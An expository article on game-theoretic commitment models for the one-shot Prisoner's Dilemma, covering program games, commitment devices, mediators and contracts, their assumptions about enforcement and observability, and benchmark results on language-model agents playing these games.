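# What commitment models in game theory assume about enforcement, observability, opting out and timing

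## Why a binding commitment can change a one-shot game

In game theory, a commitment is a step by which a player binds its own later choice. A buyer might sign a contract with a penalty clause, or a company might hand a decision to an agent whose instructions nobody can change in time. Such a step removes options, but economists have argued since the 1950s that a player can gain by it, and in some games both sides gain. Program games, commitment-device games, mediated games and contract models each take an ordinary game without commitments, the *base game*, and add a way for the players to bind themselves. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the usual base game for showing what this addition can do.

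### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Two players each choose, once and at the same moment, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Textbooks label these payoffs R = 2 (reward), P = 1 (punishment), T = 3 (temptation) and S = 0 (sucker's payoff). In each cell of the table, the first number is the payoff to Row, who chooses the row, and the second is the payoff to Column, who chooses the column.

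| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers represent everything a player cares about, so a player who would feel guilty about defecting has different payoffs and is playing a different game. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, uses the same four numbers and notes that cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2.

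If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, so Row does not need to guess what Column will do. Defecting *strictly dominates* cooperating, meaning that it gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent chooses. The game is symmetric, so defection dominates for Column too. If both players choose the better action, they get 1 each, although they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

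A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switches to cooperation alone falls from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not, since a player who switches to defection alone rises from 2 to 3. The outcomes where only one player cooperates are not equilibria either, because that player would gain by defecting. Randomising adds no further equilibrium. If Row cooperates with probability *p* and Column with probability *q*, Row's expected payoff is 1 + 2*q* − *p*, which falls as *p* rises for any *q*. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium of the base game.

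A player's *minmax payoff* is the lowest payoff the other players can hold it to when it plays its best response. In the formula, Row's best response is always *p* = 0, which gives Row 1 + 2*q*. Column minimizes this by setting *q* = 0, which leaves Row with 1. The minmax payoff is 1 for each player, which equals the equilibrium payoff here, though the two differ in many other games. The minmax payoff matters for commitments because it measures the worst punishment that one player can impose on another.

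Language models told to maximise their own points mostly defect, as the theory predicts. Tewolde and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and three related games. Five defected almost every time, while GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The prompts did not name the games, but a model might still have recognised the payoffs. The models were instructed to be selfish, as the theory assumes, and an agent with other instructions might well play differently.

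Talking beforehand does not remove the problem, because if nothing enforces the players' promises, each player still gains 1 by breaking its promise, whatever the other does.

### How giving up options can pay

The classic account of why a player might want fewer options comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. The seller would accept $16,000 if that were the only way to sell, but knows what the house is worth to the buyer. If the buyer announces that he will pay no more than $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe him, because at $19,000 the buyer would still come out $1,000 ahead.

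Now suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. At a price of $19,000 he would gain $1,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would be better off walking away. The same holds at every price above $16,000. His announcement is now true, and a seller who knows about the bet can either accept $16,000, in which case the buyer never pays the forfeit, or lose the sale.

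The buyer changed his own incentives, and therefore what the seller could expect of him, without changing the seller's options. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) describes this kind of commitment in general terms as a player visibly and irreversibly reducing some of its own payoffs. The reduction has to be large enough to reverse the player's later preference. In the house example, any forfeit of $4,000 or more would be enough, since the buyer cannot gain more than that by paying above his limit. A forfeit of $500 would leave him willing to pay $19,000, and the seller would know it.

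### Why the promise has to be conditional

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the obvious commitment is to cooperate. Suppose Row arranges to be fined 2 for defecting. If Column cooperates, Row now gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − 2 = 1 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 − 2 = −1 by defecting. Row does better by cooperating in both cases, so Column can be sure that Row will cooperate.

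Column then compares 2 for cooperating with 3 for defecting, and defects. Row gets 0, which is worse than the 1 it would have had with no commitment. Any fine above 1 has this result, because it protects Column from Row's defection without giving Column a reason to cooperate. With a fine below 1, Row still defects, so it pays the fine and gains nothing from the promise.

Unconditional promises work in some games, including one that Schelling compares with the Prisoner's Dilemma. His payoffs are raised by 1 here to match the other numbers in this section. Column decides whether to rely on Row. If Column does not, both get 1 whatever Row does. If Column does, Row can honour the trust, which gives each player 2, or abuse it, which gives Row 3 and Column 0. An unconditional promise by Row to honour the trust is enough, because Column then prefers 2 to 1. Column's only reason not to rely on Row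 was fear of abuse. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player is also tempted to defect even when sure that the other will cooperate, so an unconditional promise from one does not give the other a reason to cooperate.

A *conditional commitment* solves this problem. It is a binding rule that makes one player's action depend on what the other does or has committed to. In a version of the game where Column moves first and Row sees that move before choosing, Row can bind itself in advance to cooperate if Column has cooperated and to defect otherwise. Column then gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates out of self-interest. Row gives up the chance of taking 3 but loses nothing, because without the commitment Column would have expected to be exploited and defected, leaving Row with 1. Only Row, the second mover, needs the power to bind itself in this version. Schelling concluded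 that both players need it if they move simultaneously.

Conditional commitments also pose a logical problem when players move simultaneously, because a rule such as "I do whatever you do" has no clear meaning if neither acts first. If both players adopt this rule, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with it. If one player commits to match and the other to do the opposite, no outcome satisfies both commitments. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50, which no pair of prices can satisfy. The paper's remedy is to make each commitment depend on the other player's commitment, not on the resulting action. Each shop's advertisement must then specify a price for every advertisement the rival could place.

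They illustrate the remedy with a divorce. Each spouse may hire a lawyer, and the payoffs are those of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which aggression plays the part of defection. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates when the other side has also hired a flexible lawyer and is aggressive in every other case. Lawyers recognise one another's type. Each spouse can also go without a lawyer and simply cooperate or be aggressive. With the payoffs 2, 1, 3 and 0, the spouse choosing the row receives:

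| | Other side: flexible lawyer | Other side: tough lawyer | Other side: no lawyer, cooperates | Other side: no lawyer, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flexible lawyer** | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **Tough lawyer** | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **No lawyer, cooperates** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **No lawyer, aggressive** | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

In the base game, a player who abandoned mutual cooperation raised their payoff from 2 to 3. Here, as the first column shows, a spouse who gives up the flexible lawyer while the other side keeps one drops from 2 to 1 or 0, because the other lawyer turns aggressive in response. Hiring two flexible lawyers is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and a game played once ends in cooperation. Hiring the flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives and sometimes better, a property called *weak dominance*.

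Mutual aggression is still possible, however. No choice earns a player more than 1 against a tough lawyer, so both players choosing tough lawyers is also an equilibrium. The lawyers make cooperation possible for self-interested players but do not guarantee it.

### What a folk theorem says

The divorce example is one case of a broader result. A *folk theorem* states that every achievable outcome giving each player at least its minmax payoff can be an equilibrium. The best-known version concerns games that the same players repeat many times, where fear of later retaliation deters them from deviating. Kalai and colleagues proved a version for games played once, using commitments instead of repetition. For any two-player game with finitely many actions, they constructed a set of conditional commitments that leaves each player free not to commit and whose equilibria yield every such outcome.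 They call it a folk theorem partly because it yields the same payoffs as the version for repeated games and partly because many authors already knew results of this type in different settings.

Each player commits to doing its part of a joint plan if the other has committed to the same plan, and otherwise to taking the action that holds the other to its minmax payoff. A player who departs from the plan can then get no more than its minmax payoff, so departing gains nothing if the plan offers at least that much.

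Achievable payoffs include averages across cells as well as the payoffs in single cells, since a plan may include a shared lottery. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the theorem therefore allows every pair of payoffs inside the four-sided region with corners (1, 1), (2.5, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2.5). At (2.5, 1), a coin toss selects either mutual cooperation or Row defecting alone. This plan is an equilibrium even though Column averages only 1, the same as it would get if nobody could commit. A folk theorem describes which payoffs commitments can support, but it gives no reason to expect the fair outcome over the lopsided one, and the players still have to settle on the same plan.

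### Four questions to ask of any model

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their commitments are mathematical constructs and may have no natural counterpart. Schelling had a related complaint that once theorists build threats and promises into a table of strategies and payoffs, the table no longer shows the enforcement, communication or timing they depended on. The lawyers' table, for example, includes no bar association to discipline a flexible lawyer who turns aggressive, and it doesn't show how one lawyer learns the other's type. Four questions make such assumptions explicit.

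In Schelling's account, enforcing a commitment requires both an authority that can punish or coerce and some way of telling that a breach has occurred. Even the house buyer's bet can be undone, because the seller can find the third party and offer a modest sum to release the buyer. The third party otherwise expects to collect nothing, and so has reason to accept.

The effect of a commitment depends on who sees it and when. If a buyer commits himself by making a bet that the seller never hears about, he gains no advantage and takes a needless risk. Conditional commitments require more information, because a flexible lawyer can't respond differently to flexible and tough lawyers without being able to tell them apart.

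The lawyers' table includes its lower two rows because Kalai and colleagues required that players be free not to commit. Using that freedom can hurt a player, since a spouse who hires no lawyer and intends to cooperate gets 0 against a flexible lawyer. But being unable to commit can also protect a player. Under a secret ballot, voters cannot prove how they voted, so they cannot sell their votes, and threatening them is pointless.

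The effect of a binding commitment depends partly on timing. The first person to make a binding final offer when haggling over a house wins, but the first player to make a binding, unconditional promise to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma loses. If two hagglers negotiate by post, each may sign a binding final offer before the other's letter arrives, and the sale then fails even though both wanted it.

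## Four models of commitment and what each takes for granted

Hiring a lawyer is one way to make a conditional commitment. To prove general results, theorists have to specify which commitments are available and how the players' choices determine actions and payoffs. In program games, the players submit computer programs. In commitment-device games, they choose abstract devices, such as the lawyers. In mediated games, they can let a third party play for them, and in contract models, they agree on payments. Each model makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium of the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 2, 1, 3 and 0.

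### Program games

Two programmers each decide whether to open their private disk space to public use. Each prefers both spaces open to both closed, but does best when only the other's is open. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Tennenholtz has each programmer write the decision as a program and submit it to a shared computer, which runs the two programs together.

On such a computer a program is a set of instructions and also a file that other programs can read, a double role that Tennenholtz traces to John von Neumann's work in the 1940s. A program can therefore open the other player's program, compare it with its own text and act on the result. The simplest useful rule is:

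> If the other program is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

In a *program game*, each player chooses one program from a set of valid programs. Together, the programs determine a probability distribution over each player's actions, and so each player's expected payoff. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning a set of programs from which no player can gain by submitting a different one.

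If both players submit the rule above, the texts match, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If Row submits anything else, the texts differ, so Column's program defects and Row gets at most 1. Row also can't submit the matching text and then defect, because the text determines the action. Either player would lose at least 1 by switching, so the pair of identical programs is an equilibrium. The rule does as well as the flexible lawyer in the divorce example.

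The rule compares texts, which can differ even when they mean the same thing. If the programmers word it differently, or one of them types an extra space, both programs defect and each player gets 1. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, repeat an earlier objection that the test is too fragile for practical use. Their own programs try to prove things about each other instead of comparing texts.

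Tennenholtz extends the construction to any game with finitely many players and actions. The players first need a plan, which gives each of them an action or a probability of playing each action. The program contains the whole plan and, for every player, a list of the strategies by which the others can hold that player to its minmax payoff. When the program runs on behalf of one player, it does the following:

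1. Compare the other players' programs with its own text, one after another.
2. If one of them differs, play the listed punishment against that program's owner and stop.
3. If they all match, play this player's part of the plan.

Each program knows which player it is running for, so identical texts can produce different actions. The punishment deters deviations just as it does in the commitment folk theorem. It follows that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly those that the players can reach by randomizing independently and that give each player at least its minmax payoff (Tennenholtz's theorem). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these include unequal payoffs such as 1 for Row and 2.5 for Column, when Row always cooperates and Column cooperates half the time.

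The definition lets every program read the full text of every other, but it takes for granted that the text a program reads is the one that runs. Observability is therefore only partly specified, and so is enforcement. Tennenholtz points out that the shared computer works out which action each program selects but need not be the authority that carries it out. In the disk example, running the program produces the instruction "open", and the model assumes that the disk then opens.

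Players cannot opt out of a program game. Tennenholtz assigns a very bad payoff to anyone who submits an invalid program and very good payoffs to the others, so nobody has a reason to submit one. A player who wants to play the base game as it is can submit a one-line program that defects, but the other programs can read that line and respond to it. Players choose their programs simultaneously, and the definition includes no later stage for reading a rival's program and revising one's own. Tennenholtz uses a programming language without loops, so every program finishes and produces an action.

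### Commitment-device games

The model by Kalai and colleagues doesn't use code. Each player *i* chooses a device from a set *D*ᵢ, and a *joint response function R* assigns a pair of actions to every pair of devices. If the players choose devices *d*₁ and *d*₂, they receive the base-game payoffs of the actions *R*(*d*₁, *d*₂). In the divorce example, *R*(flexible, flexible) is mutual cooperation and *R*(flexible, tough) is mutual aggression. *R* can be any function that gives exactly one pair of actions for every pair of devices, which rules out the two shops whose advertisements each undercut the other.

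The flexible lawyers already solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the folk theorem needs a richer set of devices. Kalai and colleagues build each device from a plan, a number between 0 and 1 and a fallback action. If the two devices contain different plans, each plays its fallback. If they contain the same plan, *R* carries it out, using the two numbers to settle any lottery in the plan. To achieve mutual cooperation, both players choose the plan "both cooperate" with defection as the fallback. If one player chooses a different plan, the other's device defects, and the player who deviated gets at most 1.

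The two numbers replace the trusted coin that, in the earlier plan, selected either mutual cooperation or Row defecting alone. *R* adds the numbers, drops the whole part and selects mutual cooperation if the result is below 0.5. If Row picks 0.7 and Column picks 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and the result is 0.3, so both cooperate. As long as one player picks its number at random, the result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 whatever the other picks, so the other cannot rig this *jointly controlled lottery*.

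A shared lottery lets the players coordinate their actions in a way that independent randomising can't. This makes no difference to the payoffs they can reach in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where players who randomise independently can already reach every achievable pair. Kalai and colleagues therefore compare their theorem with Tennenholtz's in a different game, where a trend-setter and a copier can each fight in one of two styles or relinquish a prize worth 10. If both fight, the copier does better when their styles match and the trend-setter does better when they differ.

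| | Copier: style A | Copier: style B | Copier: relinquish |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trend-setter: style A** | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 10, 0 |
| **Trend-setter: style B** | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 10, 0 |
| **Trend-setter: relinquish** | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

The minmax payoff is 2 for each player, because an opponent who mixes the two styles evenly holds it to 2. With a shared lottery, the players can toss a coin to decide who relinquishes, which gives each an average of 5. Without one, suppose each relinquishes with probability *q* and otherwise fights, choosing either style with equal probability. Each then expects

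10*q*(1 − *q*) + 2(1 − *q*)² = 2 + 6*q* − 8*q*².

This expression is largest at *q* = 3/8, where it equals 3⅛. The players lose the rest of the value because they sometimes make the same choice. They both fight about 39% of the time and both relinquish about 14% of the time. Kalai and colleagues give 3⅛ each as the best equal payoffs under Tennenholtz's theorem. If the trend-setter relinquishes 33.6% of the time, the copier relinquishes 41.4% of the time, and both otherwise fight in style A, each gets slightly more, about 3.14, which is still far below 5.

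This shortfall comes from how the randomising is done, not from the use of programs. In Tennenholtz's analysis, each player submits one definite program, and the programs randomise separately when they run. In the device model, the devices contain no randomness and the players randomise when choosing them, so *R* can combine the two numbers into one draw. Tennenholtz mentions that players could randomise over programs but leaves this for further study.

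The same game shows why a device should not have access to everything. To punish the copier, the trend-setter has to be unpredictable, so it picks style A or B at random as its fallback. If the copier's device could detect that choice, the copier would match the style and get 3 instead of the intended 2. The construction therefore lets devices react to each other's plans but never to each other's fallback actions. *R* specifies how much information each device can use, but the definition leaves out how a device gets information about the other device.

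The model also explicitly includes an option not to commit, which program games lack. A player can choose a neutral device, which plays a fixed action that the opponent's device cannot detect. Players choose their devices simultaneously and never replace them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a fuller model would let commitments build up gradually and be only partly visible.

The model's only assumption about enforcement is that the actions *R*(*d*₁, *d*₂) take place. Kalai and colleagues ask where devices come from but leave open whether an outside body supplies them or the players make their own. When they apply the model to shops that advertise conditional prices, they suggest that the newspaper or some legal entity should check that every pair of advertisements leads to definite prices. This check would reject an advertisement that left prices undefined, but somebody else would have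 to make a shop charge its advertised price.

### Mediated games

A mediator is a third party that plays for those who ask it to. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) restates Monderer and Tennenholtz's formal definition. Each player has a set of messages it may send to the mediator, and a player who sends nothing chooses its own action. For every possible group of players who send a message, the mediator has a strategy that it plays on the group's behalf, which may include a shared lottery. The simplest kind, a *minimal* mediator, accepts only one message, which amounts to "play for me". Monderer and Tennenholtz showed that a minimal mediator is enough to produce any equilibrium in which everyone delegates.

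Delegating then becomes a third action in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Row's payoffs are:

| | Column delegates | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row delegates** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Row cooperates** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Row defects** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

If Column delegates, Row gets 2 by delegating and at most 1 by playing for itself, so delegation by both players is an equilibrium. Whatever Column does, Row does at least as well by delegating as by defecting. The equilibrium depends on the mediator defecting for a lone delegator. If the mediator cooperated instead, Row could defect against a delegating Column and get 3, and Column would have no reason to delegate. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, because a player who delegates while the other defects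 still gets 1.

According to Ivanov and colleagues, Monderer and Tennenholtz were mainly interested in agreements that groups of players, as well as individuals, have no reason to leave. Mutual delegation in the Prisoner's Dilemma meets this stricter test because no outcome gives both players more than 2. Monderer and Tennenholtz also proved that every symmetric game, where the players' positions are interchangeable, has a mediator that makes the outcome with the highest total payoff an equilibrium.

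Tewolde and colleagues tried mediation on language models in the same game. Six models proposed mediators and voted on the proposals, then decided whether to delegate to the winner. Their average payoff was 1.83, compared with 1.10 in the base game. GPT-4o got only 1.31, and across the games in the study it often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. The result shows that most of the models understood the offer, but not whether they would have trusted a mediator that might depart from its rule, because the experiment's software carried out each rule.

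The definition doesn't cover that possibility, because it takes the mediator's strategy as given. A player who delegates cannot defect afterwards, because the mediator now chooses the action and always follows its rule. Ivanov and colleagues trained a mediator by reinforcement learning and treated it as an agent with its own goal, which was to maximize the total payoff of the players who delegate. They found that training for this goal alone could lead players to refuse to delegate, so they added constraints to make delegating worthwhile for each player.

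Mediation needs less mutual observation than program games do. The players must know the mediator's rule, and the mediator must know who delegated, but neither player needs to inspect the other. A mediator may also know more. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, in *Routing Mediators*, classify mediators by their information and study how it affects the agreements they can support.

The definition lets any player stay out, but staying out does not restore the base game, because the mediator observes who has stayed out and can change how it plays for those who delegated. In the basic model, the mediator's rule is set before the players decide whether to delegate. They decide simultaneously, and a player who has delegated cannot reverse the decision.

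### Contract models

Contracts leave players free to choose any action but change the payoffs. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, define a *formal contract* as a rule that assigns each player a transfer for every combination of actions. The transfers for each combination add up to zero. The contract can also specify a payment on signing. One player proposes the contract, and any other player can veto it. If anyone does, they all play the base game unchanged. Otherwise, each player's payoff is its base-game payoff plus its transfer. The paper also covers games with many steps, where transfers can depend on the state of the game, but the version described here is enough for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

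Suppose the contract requires a defector to pay the other player 1.5. If both defect, the two payments cancel.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Row defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Row now gains 0.5 by cooperating whether Column cooperates or defects, and the same holds for Column, so cooperation strictly dominates defection for both. More generally, with a transfer of *t*, a player facing a cooperator gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − *t* by defecting. A player facing a defector gets *t* by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is therefore better in both cases when *t* is greater than 1. The fine on Row in the previous section failed because it changed only Row's incentives. The contract binds both players and compensates a cooperator whose opponent defects.

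The players still have to agree to the contract. Each expects 2 under it and 1 without it, so a responder who reasons ahead will accept. Christoffersen and colleagues use *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, which requires every player's strategy to be a best response at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. A responder therefore cannot credibly threaten to defect under a contract that makes cooperation more profitable. They prove that, with one proposer and a wide enough range of possible contracts, every such equilibrium yields the highest total payoff.

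However, the players need not share the gain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Row can propose the same contract with an added clause that Column pays 1 on signing. Both then cooperate, and Row ends up with 3 and Column with 1, the same as Column would get without a contract. The proposer also takes the whole improvement in the general proof, leaving the others indifferent between accepting and refusing. The payoffs (3, 1) lie outside the region the folk theorem allows for this game, where no player can average more than 2.5. A contract can divide an outcome's total payoff differently, whereas programs, devices and mediators can only select among the base game's outcomes.

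In some games, only a transfer will help. Tewolde and colleagues give an example in which Player 1 gets 1 by doing nothing and 0 by doing a job, but Player 2 can use the completed job to gain 10. Player 1 can always secure 1, and would expect less than 1 from any plan that gives the job some probability. A folk theorem for this game therefore supports only the outcome in which Player 1 does nothing. If Player 2 commits to paying 5 for the job, each player ends up with 5.

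The guarantee that every equilibrium is efficient depends on the order of moves. Christoffersen and colleagues report that if two or more players can propose contracts, some equilibria fall short of the highest total. Tewolde and colleagues had all their language models propose contracts, vote on them and then accept or reject the winner. In that version, rejecting the contract and defecting remains an equilibrium, because a player who expects others to reject gains nothing by accepting. The models still averaged 1.84 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, almost the same as with mediators.

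Christoffersen and colleagues write that "there is no concept of 'breaking' a contract", because players respond to the changed payoffs. A player can defect, but the transfer then follows automatically. The model therefore assumes that something compels the payment rather than the action. It also requires payoffs that one player can transfer to another. Tewolde and colleagues point out that this is often impossible, for example when an owner is attached to an object that means little to anyone else.

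A contract does not require players to read each other's programs, but its transfers must depend on something that reveals who deviated. Christoffersen and colleagues show that the contract need not refer to actions if the resulting state of the game always identifies the deviator. In their Cleanup game, where apples grow only if someone clears waste from a river, a contract can pay for each piece of waste removed.

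In this model, unlike the others, a veto leads to ordinary play of the base game without punishment, so a player who refuses can expect a base-game equilibrium payoff. In games where that payoff is higher than the minmax payoff, a contract has to offer more than a conditional program would. The acceptance stage also matters because, as Tewolde and colleagues note, Jackson and Wilkie found that payments players promise unilaterally do not achieve cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

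### Stated and tacit assumptions

In the table, assumptions marked "stated" appear in a model's definition or its accompanying text. Those marked "tacit" are missing from the definition, but the result also depends on them.

| | Enforcement | Observability | Opt-out | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Program games** | *Stated:* a program's output is its owner's action. *Tacit:* someone carries the action out. | *Stated:* every program can read the others in full. *Tacit:* the text on view is the program that runs. | *Stated:* an invalid program brings a penalty. *Tacit:* everyone takes part. | *Stated:* the selected actions take place in parallel. *Tacit:* nobody rewrites a program after reading another. |
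| **Commitment-device games** | *Stated:* *R* determines the actions. *Tacit:* something makes the devices act as *R* prescribes. | *Stated:* *R* fixes what each device responds to. *Tacit:* devices recognise each other correctly. | *Stated:* players may choose neutral devices. *Tacit:* nothing outside the model gives their choice away. | *Stated:* both players choose once, without seeing the other's choice. *Tacit:* neither can swap devices later. |
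| **Mediated games** | *Stated:* the mediator plays for those who delegate. *Tacit:* it keeps to its rule. | *Stated:* the mediator knows who delegated. *Tacit:* players can trust the published rule to be the real one. | *Stated:* any player may act for itself. *Tacit:* the mediator cannot block that player's actions. | *Stated:* players decide whether to delegate before anyone acts. *Tacit:* the mediator's rule does not change afterwards. |
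| **Contract models** | *Stated:* an accepted contract changes the payoffs. *Tacit:* someone collects and pays the transfers. | *Stated:* transfers depend on actions, or on states that reveal them. *Tacit:* whoever makes the transfers observes these correctly. | *Stated:* any player can veto, which leaves the base game. *Tacit:* a veto has no other cost. | *Stated:* players propose, accept or reject, then act. *Tacit:* nobody renegotiates after accepting. |

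The entries in the enforcement column have the least support in the models' definitions. Each definition describes what a commitment does once it holds, but none includes a guarantor who might fail or who would need a reason to enforce it. The models treat observability and opting out more explicitly, but their assumptions differ, and the differences become visible when one model is substituted for another.

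### Translating between the models

Program games and device games are the most similar of the four models. Critch and colleagues treat them as one formalism, in which a player's source code is its device and the running program is the response function. To turn a program game into a device game, let *D*ᵢ be the set of valid programs and let *R* give the actions they output. Programs that randomise need an adjustment, because a device always gives a definite action. More importantly, the conversion loses a detail about observability. In the program game, one program learns about another by reading a file that may not be genuine, whereas the device game replaces this step with the table *R* and so leaves out the question of authenticity.

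A programmer could also write a finite table *R* into a program and add a label such as "flexible" or "tough". The program would read the other program's label and look up its response in the table. But a program labelled "flexible" could contain an instruction to defect, so to be safe, each program has to check that everything apart from the label matches its own text. Flexible lawyers don't need this check, because the definition of *R* guarantees that a flexible lawyer behaves flexibly.

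This translation loses the neutral device. If every program is open to inspection, other programs can distinguish one that always cooperates from one that always defects and treat them differently. Critch and colleagues note that the device model lets designers decide whether their agents are open to inspection. Tennenholtz's model doesn't give designers that choice, so a program game that keeps the neutral device needs an extra rule that lets some programs stay closed.

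A mediator is easy to express as a pair of devices. Delegating corresponds to choosing a flexible lawyer, and acting for oneself corresponds to going without one. The table for the mediated Prisoner's Dilemma is the lawyers' table with the tough lawyer removed. Conversely, a mediator who accepts many different messages can reproduce any device game if each message names a device and the mediator carries out *R*. The two versions have the same payoffs but require different kinds of trust. Two devices have to recognise each other, and each has to bind its owner. With a mediator, the players need not show each other anything, but both depend on the same third party to report correctly who delegated and to follow its rule. If the plan includes a lottery, the mediator can toss the coin, whereas the devices need a lottery that both players control.

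Contracts fit the device model if they specify actions. Kalai and colleagues imagine a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office with a large pile of contracts, where a sale takes effect only if both sign the same one. Devices can only select actions from the base game, so a contract that specifies transfers is harder to fit. It fits if paying is added to the base game as an action, so that a device can play "cooperate and pay 1". The device then has to guarantee the payment as well as the cooperation.

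A contract can also work like a device if it attaches a large enough transfer to every departure from the plan, so that following the plan is the dominant choice. This works only for players who care about the transfer and can pay it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a device that cooperates leaves its owner no way to defect, but a player who cannot pay the transfer can sign the contract, defect and keep the payoff of 3.

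## Who guarantees that a commitment is carried out

A contract does not bind a player if nobody can collect the transfer from them. The other three models have similar weak points, which their definitions rule out. Asking what a player would have to do to break a commitment after the other side has relied on it helps identify these weak points.

### What a player would have to break

In the disk-space example, suppose both programmers submit the matching program and both programs output "open". If Row then left its own disk closed, Row would get 3 and Column would get 0. Whether Row can do this depends on who controls the disk, which Tennenholtz does not specify. If the programmers keep control of their own disks, submitting matching programs amounts to exchanging promises.

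A spouse with a flexible lawyer would break the commitment by telling the lawyer to turn aggressive just as the other lawyer cooperates. The device model has no stage at which the spouse could do this, because the response function *R* maps the pair of devices directly to the pair of actions.

A player could breach a commitment to a mediator by delegating and then acting anyway, perhaps by using a password they never gave up. The formal definition in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) rules this out, because the mediator's output replaces the action of every player who delegated. Experimenters can create the same certainty by telling players that delegation is binding. In the marketplace simulation of *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), the trading agents' prompt includes the rule that if both delegate,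 "mediator executes, neither can defect". If neither delegates, they make a "normal unenforceable trade".

A defector can escape a contract's penalty by avoiding payment, so the guarantor must be able to take something the defector owns but doesn't need to control what the defector does. This is often easier to arrange. For example, a court can take money from a bank account.

Kalai and colleagues left open where commitment devices come from. Xiong (2018), in *Commitment Design*, studies the case where an outside body supplies them. A social planner enforces a *commitment protocol*, which specifies who makes commitments, in what order, and when they take effect. The planner knows which games the players might face but not which one they will play. In Xiong's main protocol, the players take turns announcing commitments and then vote on the whole package. If everyone accepts, the commitments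 bind. If anyone refuses, another round begins. If the players have not accepted a package by the end of the last round, they play the base game without commitments.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one round is enough for cooperation. If Row announces that it will cooperate and Column announces that it will defect, Row votes no and both get 1. If Column also announces cooperation, both vote yes and get 2, so Column announces cooperation. Xiong proves more generally that, in finite games, the protocol with enough rounds leads to an outcome that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off. This holds in every subgame-perfect equilibrium if no player is indifferent between outcomes that matter to others, and in at least one such equilibrium otherwise.

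Xiong models enforcement by adding an outcome, such as a large fine on everyone, that is worse for every player than any other outcome. All players receive it if play departs from the accepted commitments. The planner does not need to work out who was at fault, but the fine also falls on players who kept their commitments. By the time the planner has to impose the fine, it only makes the players worse off, so a planner who cares about efficiency has a reason not to impose it. The model does not address this problem, because Xiong's planner has no payoffs and makes no choices during the game.

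### Enforcement that works some of the time

The following calculations add an unreliable guarantor to the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, with R = 2, P = 1, T = 3 and S = 0. They do not come from the literature.

Row and Column have submitted matching programs, and both programs output "cooperate". Before the actions take effect, Row tries to override its own output and defect. The guarantor blocks the attempt with probability *q*. If it succeeds, Row's cooperation goes ahead and Row also loses *F*, which might be a fine or a deposit. If it fails, Row defects against a cooperator. An honest Row gets R, and a Row that attempts the override expects

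(1 − *q*)T + *q*(R − *F*).

Honesty is at least as good as the attempt if

*qF* ≥ (1 − *q*)(T − R).

The left side is the expected penalty, and the right side is the expected gain from getting away with it. Since T − R is 1 here, the condition becomes *q* ≥ 1/(1 + *F*).

| Penalty *F* for a blocked attempt | Lowest *q* that keeps Row honest |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 |
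| 9 | 0.1 |

Without a penalty, Row loses nothing by trying to override its program, so even a guarantor that blocks 99% of attempts does not deter Row. Honest cooperation by both players is then no longer an equilibrium, but their payoffs can remain high. If both submit the matching program and try to override it, each cooperates with probability *q* and has an expected payoff of 1 + *q*, which is 1.99 when *q* is 0.99. Neither gains by submitting a different program, because the other's program would detect the difference and defect. A reliable guarantor therefore preserves most of the gain from cooperation even when both players try to cheat.

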